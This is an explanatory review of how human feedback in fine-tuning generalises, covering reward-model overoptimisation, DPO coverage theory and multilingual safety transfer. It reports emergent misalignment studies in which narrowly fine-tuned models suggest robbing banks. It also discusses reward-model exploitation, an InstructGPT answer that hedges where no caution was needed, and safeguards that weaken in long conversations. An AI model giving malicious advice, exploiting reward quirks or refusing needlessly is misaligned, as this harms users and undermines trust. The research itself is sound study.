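T is a task, δ is a target score and θ is the base model's parameters. P is any program that can run the model, and its length includes any prompt, training data or extra parameters it contains. C is thus the least information one must add to the base model to reach the target score. The hypothesis is that C is small for many tasks that would be very hard without the model.

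Some targets can be reached with very little information. None of the three base models tested solved more than 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, or about 90 words of plain text) brought one of them, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took roughly 151 kilobytes, about 275 times as much information for another six points, and even the largest programs did not do much better.

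The first few hundred bytes can produce most of the improvement, but critics are right that the rest takes many more. Ordinary post-training also raised the highest score a model could reach. For SmolLM3, a smaller model, that score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, although the post-training data included practice problems for the same test.

The small numbers measure the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it, which a company that pays contractors also has to pay for. The researchers also used the model itself to compress the text, so anything the model could already predict took up almost no space. Even so, the rankings behind InstructGPT could hold up to 77 kilobytes of information, which no longer looks too little to change a model's general manner.

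### How one lesson reaches many prompts

A language model doesn't store a separate rule for each prompt. It uses the same parameters for all of them, so an update made for one prompt also changes its answers to others. For a small update by the simplest training method, the size of this side effect is approximately

change in log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η · g(x, y) · g(x′, y′)

After the model trains on prompt x with answer y, the formula gives the effect on another prompt x′ with answer y′. Each g is a gradient, a list with one number for each parameter. Each number measures how strongly a small increase in that parameter would raise the answer's log-probability. The product of the two lists is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The learning rate is η.

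If a model has three parameters and the gradient for the English bear story is (2, 1, 0), training on that story raises its log-probability by η × (4 + 1 + 0) = 5η. If the gradient for the French frog story is (2, 0, 1), its log-probability rises by η × (4 + 0 + 0) = 4η, although nobody trained on it. The log-probability for a prompt with gradient (0, 0, 3) would not change.

In a real model, two prompts have overlapping gradients when the model processes them with the same internal features. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to some property of the text, such as its language or tone. A feature for "this is a request, so carry it out" would be active for both the bear and frog prompts. For the socks prompt, the model would have to use a feature for doubtful premises, which demonstrations of ordinary requests rarely involve.

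The formula also suggests why LIMA's mixture worked. Each example pushes the parameters partly towards its own topic and partly towards the style they all share. Across a thousand varied examples, the pushes towards topics largely cancel out because they point in different directions, while the pushes towards the shared style add up.

### Insecure code and bank robbery

The same process can spread bad behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes two controls that did not produce the effect, one using secure code and the other using insecure code that the prompts presented as educational.

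In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a version fine-tuned only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme, among other things.

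The subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than the obviously wrong ones, which is a problem for anyone who relies on reviewers to catch the most harmful examples.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The grader returned only a score, whereas a demonstration gives a model hundreds of words to imitate. Because so little information was enough, the researchers suggest that the model already had some internal representation of bad behaviour, and that training only had to make it more active.

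They looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. Of 2.1 million features, they examined the 1,000 that had become most active after training on wrong answers. The feature with the strongest influence on misalignment normally activates on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Several others activate on sarcasm.

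The researchers found that strengthening the toxic-persona feature in ordinary GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and that weakening it in the misaligned versions reduced the bad behaviour. Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that a model playing a bad one is more likely to give wrong advice about cars. Training on such advice would therefore strengthen the bad character, making the model behave badly in other matters too.

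Two studies fit this account. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, as one would expect if the two sets of prompts share features. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used a small artificial world in which the researchers controlled all the pretraining data. On a hard task, the unwanted behaviour spread further after a few steps of bad fine-tuning when the model had seen more of it in pretraining. The ratio of this spread to the change on the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37.

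### How solid is emergent misalignment?

Other researchers have produced the effect in many models. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the openly available Olmo 3 7B gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers over 40% of the time. The rate varied widely across the 44 test questions and was generally highest on those about safety and harm, which most resembled the bad advice.

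*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) disputes how robust the phenomenon is. Its experiments also produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but the result depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the data. At first, a handful of good examples appeared to realign the models almost immediately, but most of this effect came from differences in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

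This casts some doubt on an encouraging result from OpenAI. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and repaired it with 35 updates of four examples each. Training on secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The repair may be real, but length could have contributed here too, and a low score after a short repair doesn't show that the model will stay aligned after more training on bad data.

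The exact rates deserve little weight. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that they change substantially when a different judge or threshold is used on the same answers, and that the usual score conflates misalignment with a general loss of ability. It also describes the cause of the broad spread as unresolved. The persona explanation has the best experimental support among the work described here, because strengthening and weakening the feature changed the behaviour. But different datasets activated different sets of features, so a single villain persona is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

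### What this means for contractors' mistakes

These experiments used deliberately bad data, nearly all of it written by a model, whereas contractors' mistakes are mostly of another kind. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary human-written data, it became broadly misaligned only if training had also made it slightly incoherent or if the starting model was already slightly misaligned. In mixtures of good and bad answers, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the toxic-persona feature was already more active when 5% of the answers were bad, a level at which the model still passed the behavioural test.

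An error rate can't be compared directly with these thresholds, because mistakes largely cancel out unless many contractors make the same ones. If most contractors reward the same bad habit, it can appear even in answers on subjects that no contractor worked on.

In a mild example from InstructGPT, OpenAI told its contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, which is sensible for hard questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately, then discussed the density of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned the contractors' preference for cautious answers and applied it to questions that didn't call for caution.

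Developers depend on this spread because they could never pay people to label every request. They can't easily keep it for good habits and prevent it for bad ones, and checking answers one by one won't always reveal which kind they are teaching. In experiments by Betley and colleagues, the training code had security holes whether or not the prompts said it was for educational use, but the model became malicious only when they didn't.

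## What decides behaviour where nobody gave feedback?

Most requests a model receives in use differ in some way from those that contractors worked on. Its answers to these requests depend on what the base model was already likely to write and on how the reward model scores answers unlike any that contractors compared. Contractors' choices constrain the reward model's scores for the pairs they saw, but constrain its scores for other answers much less.

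### Many reward models fit the same comparisons

Suppose that contractors compare pairs of bear stories, and that in every pair the better story is also the longer one. A reward model could predict their choices from length, from quality or from a mixture of the two. Let its score be

r = a · length + b · quality

with units chosen so that the better story in each pair is one unit longer and one unit better. The difference in score is then a + b for every pair. If contractors pick the better story 88% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula requires a difference of 2, and any a and b that add up to 2 fit the data equally well.

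Now the model writes two new stories, one a unit longer and the other a unit better. The difference in score is a − b, and the reward models that agreed about every earlier pair give very different predictions:

| a | b | Predicted preference for the better story in the contractors' pairs | Predicted preference for the longer, worse story in the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
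| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 3 | −1 | 88% | 98% |

The comparisons underdetermine the reward model, meaning they support several incompatible versions of it equally well. Another 100,000 comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would all measure a + b again. A few hundred pairs in which the shorter story was better would distinguish between the versions.

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) treats such cases as shortcut learning. In its main example, most of the preferred answers in the training data agree with the user, so the reward model learns to reward agreement. It then ranks answers wrongly when the better one contradicts the user. The usual test on held-out comparisons won't reveal the problem, because most of the preferred answers there agree with the user too.

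Training ends at one of the solutions that fit the contractors' choices, and in the bear example the starting values of a and b determine which one. The predictions for the pairs the contractors compared depend only on a + b, so each update changes a and b by the same amount, and a − b never changes. A reward model that starts with a = 1 and b = 0 ends with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, and predicts that 73% of people will prefer the longer, worse story. If the starting values are swapped, it predicts 27%, although the contractors made the same choices.

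Real reward models have billions of parameters and don't behave this neatly. But developers usually build them from language models, so whatever the comparisons don't determine probably stays close to how pretraining left it.

### From rewards to probabilities

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting has an ideal end point, which a formula gives exactly:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

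π, π₀ and r have the same meaning as in the InstructGPT formula, except that π₀ can also be a base model without any fine-tuning. β is the reciprocal of the penalty size in that formula, so a large β means a weak penalty. Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

At the best trade-off between reward and penalty, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. The quantity r − (1/β) · log(π / π₀) must therefore be the same for every answer, and solving for π gives the formula.

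Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with base probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the reward model gives both the same score, the exponential factors cancel and the probabilities don't change. If the second answer scores higher and β times the difference in reward is 3, its weight becomes 0.1 × e³, or about 2.01. The first answer's weight stays at 0.9, so its probability falls to 0.9 / 2.91, or about 0.31.

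The same reward has much less effect on an answer the base model hardly ever gives. If the second answer had started at one in a million, a difference of 3 would have raised it to about 20 in a million. The difference would have to be 13.8 to make the two answers equally likely.

If the reward model scores two answers equally, their relative probability stays as it was in the base model, no matter how much feedback people gave on other subjects. This holds only at the ideal end point of training. Real training stops earlier, and updates for one prompt also affect others. Reward models also seldom score two answers equally. They return a score for any text, including text that the human comparisons give no information about.

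### Love and freedom

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of such a score comes from the base model. It covers ten public reward models that ranked high on RewardBench, a test developers use to compare them. Six were built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models.

The researchers had each reward model score one-word answers to 54 questions. Half the questions were variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asked for the worst thing. The answers came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure agency and communion in people's language. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", relate to a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", relate to other people.

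When asked about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words of agency higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words of communion lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, which the team calls a medium effect. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma-based models had on average five words of communion and none of agency, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 of communion and 2.3 of agency.

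These ten models differ in size and training data as well as in their base. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. However, an earlier study by some of the same researchers included two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

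The team traced the difference back to the language models. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B already showed it in the probabilities they gave to 82 nouns, both before and after their developers had trained them to follow instructions. The researchers also turned the formula for the trained model around:

r(x, y) = (1/β) · log( π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x) ) + a constant for each prompt

On this reading, the difference between any two language models amounts to a reward that would turn the first into the second. The researchers weighted each word's reward by how often the two models would use it, so that odd words that neither would ever write didn't dominate. From Gemma to Llama, the word "Freedom" gained the most, and "Love" lost more than anything except a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 models with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters, and the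 gap generally grew with model size.

Christian and colleagues ran a controlled test by training their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed the same. They then used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but more data helped, and it took about 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the gap.

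Two further results suggest that 100,000 pairs isn't a general threshold. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the other models remained after training on about 100,000 pairs. The researchers also found a striking gap between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. However, that group's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, so it may also have preserved the base model's leanings. The result therefore doesn't show that 630,000 pairs would leave such a gap under ordinary training.

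Large developers have used more data than this. Llama 2 had 1.4 million comparisons, enough that the difference between love and freedom might well have disappeared. But what the comparisons cover also matters, as the bear stories show. A million comparisons of computer programs would probably teach a reward model very little about love. Christian and colleagues tested only two kinds of value during training, and they warn that base models may differ in many more.

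They name the short answers and the small models they trained (two or three billion parameters) as limits of the work. An earlier search for high-scoring answers of several words found similar patterns, so the results may also hold for longer answers. The training runs also adjusted only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save computing power, and training the whole model might remove more of the base model's influence.

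The study also didn't train a chatbot with these reward models, so it didn't test whether a reward model that scores "love" above "freedom" in a one-word quiz would push a chatbot to advise someone against taking a job abroad.

If the bias does carry over, the base model affects the result twice, through the starting probabilities and through the reward model. Suppose a language model gives "freedom" a probability of 60% and "love" 40%, and a reward model from the same family scores "freedom" 1 point higher. With a drift penalty of β = 1, training raises "freedom" to about 80%, though no contractor compared the two words. The penalty can't correct this, because it keeps the model close to the base model, which already had the bias.

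### Twenty-five reward models from one set of comparisons

Llama and Gemma come from different companies and learned from different text. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that reward models can diverge even without such differences. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes. The copies at each size differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's initial parameters and which sample of the text it learns from. They then made five reward models from each copy, again changing only the seed, which gave them 25 reward models of each size for each task.

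The 25 models were almost equally good on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models predicted people's choices with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. A developer who relied on this test would have had no reason to choose one model over another.

The researchers then used the reward models for best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Reward models from a different pretraining run scored the winners much lower than the model that had picked them did. Those from the same run scored them too high, evidently because they shared some of that model's errors. Two reward models from different runs picked different winners out of 16 answers more than half the time. Several of the 16 may be about equally good, so this disagreement is weaker evidence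 of a problem than the low scores are.

As the language model was trained with reinforcement learning against one reward model, the 25 reward models disagreed more and more about how to rank the language model's answers, especially when the penalty for drifting from its starting point was weak. Reinforcement learning favours answers that the reward model used in training scores highly, and some of those scores are high only because of that reward model's quirks.

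One response is to average several reward models, in the hope that their peculiarities cancel out. Because the zero point of each model's scores is arbitrary, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training term that kept the scores in each pair close to zero on average. Averaging helped in best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task, where a larger reward model scored the summaries for evaluation. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time, compared with 90% for summaries chosen by the average of five reward models from different pretraining runs.

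Averaging the scores of five reward models can't remove errors that all five share. In the helpfulness comparisons, roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, so the people who made the comparisons had shown no preference for lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the language model's answers were lists, both with the averaged reward and with three of the five individual reward models. In the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers, perhaps because this avoided getting numbers wrong.

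This is probably because reinforcement learning moves the model's answers so far from the labelled ones that all the reward models have to extrapolate, and they do so in the same direction. Their agreement on such an answer is therefore weak evidence that it is good. The largest of these reward models had only 3 billion parameters, but disagreement between reward models from different pretraining runs didn't disappear as size increased.

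### When further training makes answers worse

Over-optimisation is hard to measure with people, because finding where quality starts to fall takes many judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the contractors with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated its scores as the true quality of an answer and called it the "gold" model. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

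They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is the average of log(π / π₀) over the model's own answers, the same logarithm that the InstructGPT penalty contains. The gain in true quality followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b · d)

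reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The gain first rises roughly in proportion to d, then levels off and falls.

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4 for best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at 0.625 when d = a / 2b = 1.25 and returns to zero when d = a / b = 2.5. For this method the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about n = 12 and the zero at about n = 1,400. A developer would gain the most by having the reward model choose from about 12 answers. Having it choose from about 1,400 would be no better than taking the first answer, even though the reward model would score the chosen answer much higher.

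Gao and colleagues attribute most of the observed fall in true quality to answers outside the range of the small reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that range, the model will keep rewarding length after it has stopped being useful. Random error alone doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the model's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. An extra point of score then reflects half a point of true quality on average, and Gao and colleagues show that in such a case true quality keeps rising with the score.

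Reward models of every size trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Above that number, more comparisons led to better answers and less over-optimisation. Four passes through the same comparisons brought no improvement over one, but a single pass through four times as many did substantially better.

A larger language model didn't over-optimise more. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same distance. The penalty for drifting only had the same effect as stopping training early, and didn't improve the true quality at a given distance. The team cautions that this result may depend on the settings.

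The gold model can stand in for contractors, but it doesn't measure what users need. Any harm from contractors' own mistakes therefore adds to the loss these curves show.

### How much optimisation a set of comparisons supports

Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. Developers instead adjust the language model's probabilities directly, raising that of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation still occurs with such methods and that the reinforcement-learning curve describes it, with GPT-4 judging quality. A simpler quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

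Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the gain over the starting model can be at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, K is the limit on the KL divergence, and M is the number of comparisons. p is the probability that any given answer is also a candidate for a new prompt, so it measures how far feedback on one request carries over to others.

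The first term in the minimum is the limit set by divergence. The best of n random draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and picking it uses up a divergence of about log n. The second term is the limit set by the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the new prompt. The data carry no information about any other answer, so the developer can expect only average quality from it. At best, the model picks the best of the 2pM relevant answers.

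Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) from about 2.5 to about 3.6, so 500 times as much feedback raises the limit by only about 40%. The useful divergence grows with log(pM), so doubling the number of comparisons increases it by only about 0.7. A developer who optimises beyond the useful divergence risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

The limit is also lower when feedback carries over poorly to new prompts. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the gain is at most about 5.2σ. If only one answer in a thousand is relevant to a new prompt, the limit is about 3.6σ, the same as for 300 comparisons that are all relevant.

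To test the rule, the team trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a gold model with 70 billion. They measured the largest gain from best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers to choose from. A curve based on √(log M) explained between 95% and 99% of the variation, while a straight line explained only about half. The shape was similar when added noise changed about a third of the labels, although the fit was looser.

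This is strong evidence that returns diminish quickly and weaker evidence for the square root, since log M fitted the results for the smallest reward models just as well. In the theory, knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another, but a reward model is meant to generalise from one to the other. In the experiment, each prompt had 300 comparisons, so more comparisons also meant more prompts, and the results don't separate the two effects. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the rule with people's preferences or by training a language model.

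### The coverage coefficient

Learning theory has a measure of how far a trained model has moved beyond its labelled data. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between how often the trained model gives an answer and how often the labelled data contain it:

C = max π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

π is the trained model, μ is the distribution of answers in the labelled data, and the maximum is over all prompts and answers. C is 1 if the two distributions are identical. It can't be smaller, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1.

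Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A and B each make up 49.95% of the labelled data, and C makes up 0.1%. After training, the model gives answer C half the time. The coefficient is then 0.5 / 0.001, or 500.

If the reward model scores A and B perfectly but overrates C by 10 points, its average error on the labelled data is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, too small to notice. On the trained model's answers, the average error is 0.5 × 10 = 5. In general, the average error grows at most by the largest ratio between how often the trained model gives an answer and how often that answer appears in the labelled data. Here that ratio is 0.5 / 0.001 = 500, and the error grows by the full factor of 500.

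According to Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, the amount of fixed data that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to such a coefficient. If 1,000 labelled answers are enough when the coefficient is 1, the same guarantee may take 500,000 when it is 500. Their version compares the best possible behaviour with the data across combinations of situation and action, so it also rises when a kind of request is rare in the data.

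About 1.1% of the ranked prompts for InstructGPT asked for a moral judgement. If every user of a service asked for one, such prompts would be about 91 times as common as in the InstructGPT data, so the coefficient would be about 91 even if the answers were distributed as in that data.

The coefficient is a pessimistic measure because it depends on the single worst-covered answer and treats a story with one word changed as entirely different. So although a low value gives a strong guarantee, a high value doesn't prove that anything will go wrong.

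### Why a fixed set of comparisons has to cover more

DPO and reinforcement learning can start from the same comparisons, and researchers at first regarded the two methods as equivalent in theory. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that the methods need different kinds of coverage. DPO and similar methods can reach the best model only if the coverage coefficient is bounded for every model that training could produce, a condition called global coverage. Reinforcement learning needs the coefficient to be bounded only for models within a certain KL divergence of the starting point.

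The difference comes from how each method limits drift. During reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers, and the penalty applies to them. DPO uses only the answers in the fixed comparisons, so it doesn't directly restrain the probability of any other answer.

In the three-answer example, suppose that the starting model has the same probabilities as the labelled data. Contractors have compared only A with B, since C is so rare, and 73% of them preferred A. With β = 1, DPO reaches its lowest loss when A is e, or about 2.7, times as likely as B. Both of these models meet that condition:

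| | A | B | C | KL divergence from the start | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 73.0% | 26.9% | 0.1% | 0.11 | 1.5 |
| Model 2 | 7.3% | 2.7% | 90% | 5.9 | 900 |

Both models have the same DPO loss, although Model 2 nearly always gives an answer that nobody judged. If the starting model never gave answer C, the divergence could be infinite.

In reinforcement learning, Model 2 would receive a large penalty because it would keep producing C. The reward model may still overrate C, but the damage is smaller. If the reward model scored C 3 points above A, the ideal end point would give C a probability of about 3%. For C to reach 90%, the reward model would have to score it nearly 9 points above A.

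Global coverage is a demanding condition for a language model. It holds if the starting model gives every possible answer a probability of at least 1/C. Nearly any text has some probability, but a 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 10% has a probability of only 10⁻¹⁰⁰. No collection of comparisons comes close to covering all such answers.

The theorem doesn't make reinforcement learning safe. The reward model still comes from fixed comparisons unless developers keep collecting new ones. The local coefficient is always finite, but Song and colleagues point out that it can grow exponentially with the permitted divergence, so limiting divergence is not enough by itself. Their result also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the prompts in use come from the same source as those in training. It offers no guarantee for kinds of request missing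 from the data.

An experiment supports their explanation. The team combined DPO on fixed comparisons with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, calculated from the model's new, unlabelled answers. The combined method did better than DPO alone at summarising Reddit posts and on general chat tests, and it stayed closer to the starting model. It used no additional human judgements, so the improvement came from checking the model's new answers.

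DPO often works reasonably well in practice, which Song and colleagues attribute to generalisation. Several teams had noticed that it tends to lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer. If both answers are mediocre, the model should move away from both, and the probability they lose has to go to answers that nobody compared. In Song and colleagues' analysis, the model can shift it to a better answer if it generalises well from the difference between the two, but may shift it to a worse one if it doesn't.

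## Where does missing feedback make models inconsistent?

If feedback carries over imperfectly to unlabelled requests, models should be least consistent where contractors gave the least feedback. Five kinds of case are worth testing: languages other than English, long conversations, reworded requests, conflicts between principles, and long runs by AI agents. But inconsistency in these cases could have other causes. The model may have seen too little relevant text in pretraining or be too small for the task. Its written rules may contradict each other, or its developer may have intended the behaviour.

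The clearest way to separate these causes is to train copies of one model on different feedback, with everything else the same, and check whether behaviour improves where feedback was added. Few studies have done this.

### Languages

About 96% of InstructGPT's roughly 110,000 data points were counted as English. That left about 4,400 for at least 20 other languages, an average of no more than 220 each. OpenAI's team thought the true share of English might be 99% or more.

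A lack of human feedback in languages other than English would probably lead to worse answers and weaker safeguards in those languages. But pretraining text is also mostly English, which would probably have the same effect, so a gap between English and Swahili can't show whether feedback or pretraining is responsible.

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, came closest to isolating the effect of feedback. They started from Aya 23 8B, which Cohere had pretrained and fine-tuned for 23 languages but not yet trained on preferences. They trained some copies on about 50,000 preference comparisons in English, others on 10,000 in each of five languages, and others on about 2,200 in each of the 23. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each copy's answers with the original model's.

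With DPO, spreading the same number of comparisons over all 23 languages raised the average win rate from 43.3% to 47.0%. (The judge could declare ties, so a rate below 50% doesn't necessarily mean training did harm.) The effect was larger for languages with no feedback, where the win rate was 54.9% after training on five languages, compared with 46.3% after training on English alone.

All the copies had the same pretraining and the same number of parameters, so neither can explain the difference. But the multilingual comparisons may have taught the model mainly to avoid prose that sounds translated, which English comparisons couldn't teach. For each non-English prompt, one of the two answers was a machine translation from English, and it was ranked lower 91% of the time. A model also did all the ranking, so the experiment tests coverage by feedback in general, not by contractors.

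#### Refusals in twelve languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) varied the languages of safety feedback in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They used DPO to train two Llama models, which others had altered to seldom refuse anything, on pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully after this training in six lower-resource languages (those with less text available for training): Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

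| Languages of the refusal data | Examples | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 0 | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six higher-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 6.0% | 0.8% |

English refusals alone removed most of the harmful answers in languages that the training never touched. For the 70B model, adding the other languages removed most of the rest. In Slovenian, for example, the rate fell from 19.8% to 1.5%. However, the twelve-language set was also twelve times as large, so some of the gain may come from quantity. For the 8B model the order is reversed, and English alone did better than all twelve languages together. (The paper's text describes the balanced set as best for both models, but its own averages for the 8B model contradict this.)

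In further runs, the 8B model was trained on one language at a time, with the same number of examples for each. For four of the six lower-resource languages, training on English worked better than training on the language itself. After training on Latvian, the model answered 8.1% of harmful Latvian requests, compared with 6.2% after training on English. Training on Latvian also transferred poorly to English, where the model still answered 35% of harmful requests, compared with 0.9% after training on English.

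A model apparently learns more from a feedback example in a language it already knows well from pretraining, so coverage and pretraining are hard to treat as competing explanations here. The scores also somewhat overstate the safety of the English-trained 8B model. After that training, it replied to German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian users in their own language far less often, and a refusal counts as safe in the test even if the user can't read it.

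Other models differ in how well safety carries over between languages. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), after training only on higher-resource languages, Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers 1.16% of the time on one multilingual test. Qwen3 8B did so 5.88% of the time on the same test and 23.39% of the time on another. *MPO* (2025) found that three models favoured safe answers over unsafe ones by a much smaller margin in lower-resource languages.

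#### Reward models that are generous in Hindi

Reward models rank answers less accurately outside English, according to *mR3* (2025). They also give the same answer different scores in different languages, which ranking tests can't detect. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four reward models and four chatbots acting as judges on the same answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to get the highest scores, and English, French and Italian some of the lowest. Among the reward models, languages with a smaller share of web pages tended to get higher scores (rank correlation −0.81).

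On a safety test, one reward model ranked the better answer first in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs. But with the same passing score for both languages, 23% of the English answers passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. A developer who used a single passing score to filter out harmful answers would let more of them through in Ukrainian.

The Bradley–Terry formula allows this because it uses only differences between scores, and contractors normally compare answers in the same language. Another million comparisons between Ukrainian answers therefore wouldn't remove the bias. To remove it, people would have to compare answers across languages or grade them on a fixed scale.

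The formula allows the bias but doesn't cause it, and chatbots prompted to grade on a five-point scale were biased in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues found higher scores where a model was less certain about the text, which suggests that pretraining is a source of the bias. Scores still differed by language after they controlled for this uncertainty.

#### Knowledge and instructions

*Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) found that Aya Expanse 32B's scores in English, Spanish and French were 5.9 points apart on standard tests but 25.9 points apart on a test of following precise instructions. If pretraining alone explained the differences between languages, a model with similar knowledge in each should follow instructions about equally well in each. Feedback teaches models to follow instructions, so the larger gap is consistent with thin feedback in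 Spanish and French. But Qwen3 8B had a smaller gap on a newly generated mathematics test than on the standard one, so the type of test also matters.

Some performance gaps between languages may come from errors in the test. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), GPT-5 lost 17.6% in French on a task that the models solved almost perfectly in English, although French has plenty of training text. According to the paper's subtitle, translation errors and evaluation details skew such results.

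### Long conversations

The conversations in Llama 3.1's human preference data averaged 3.8 turns, where a turn is a message and its reply. When people confide in a chatbot, the conversation can last hundreds of turns. If missing feedback makes models inconsistent, we would expect their behaviour to drift as a conversation gets longer than the ones contractors judged.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates the safeguards many messages later. The company gave no figures.

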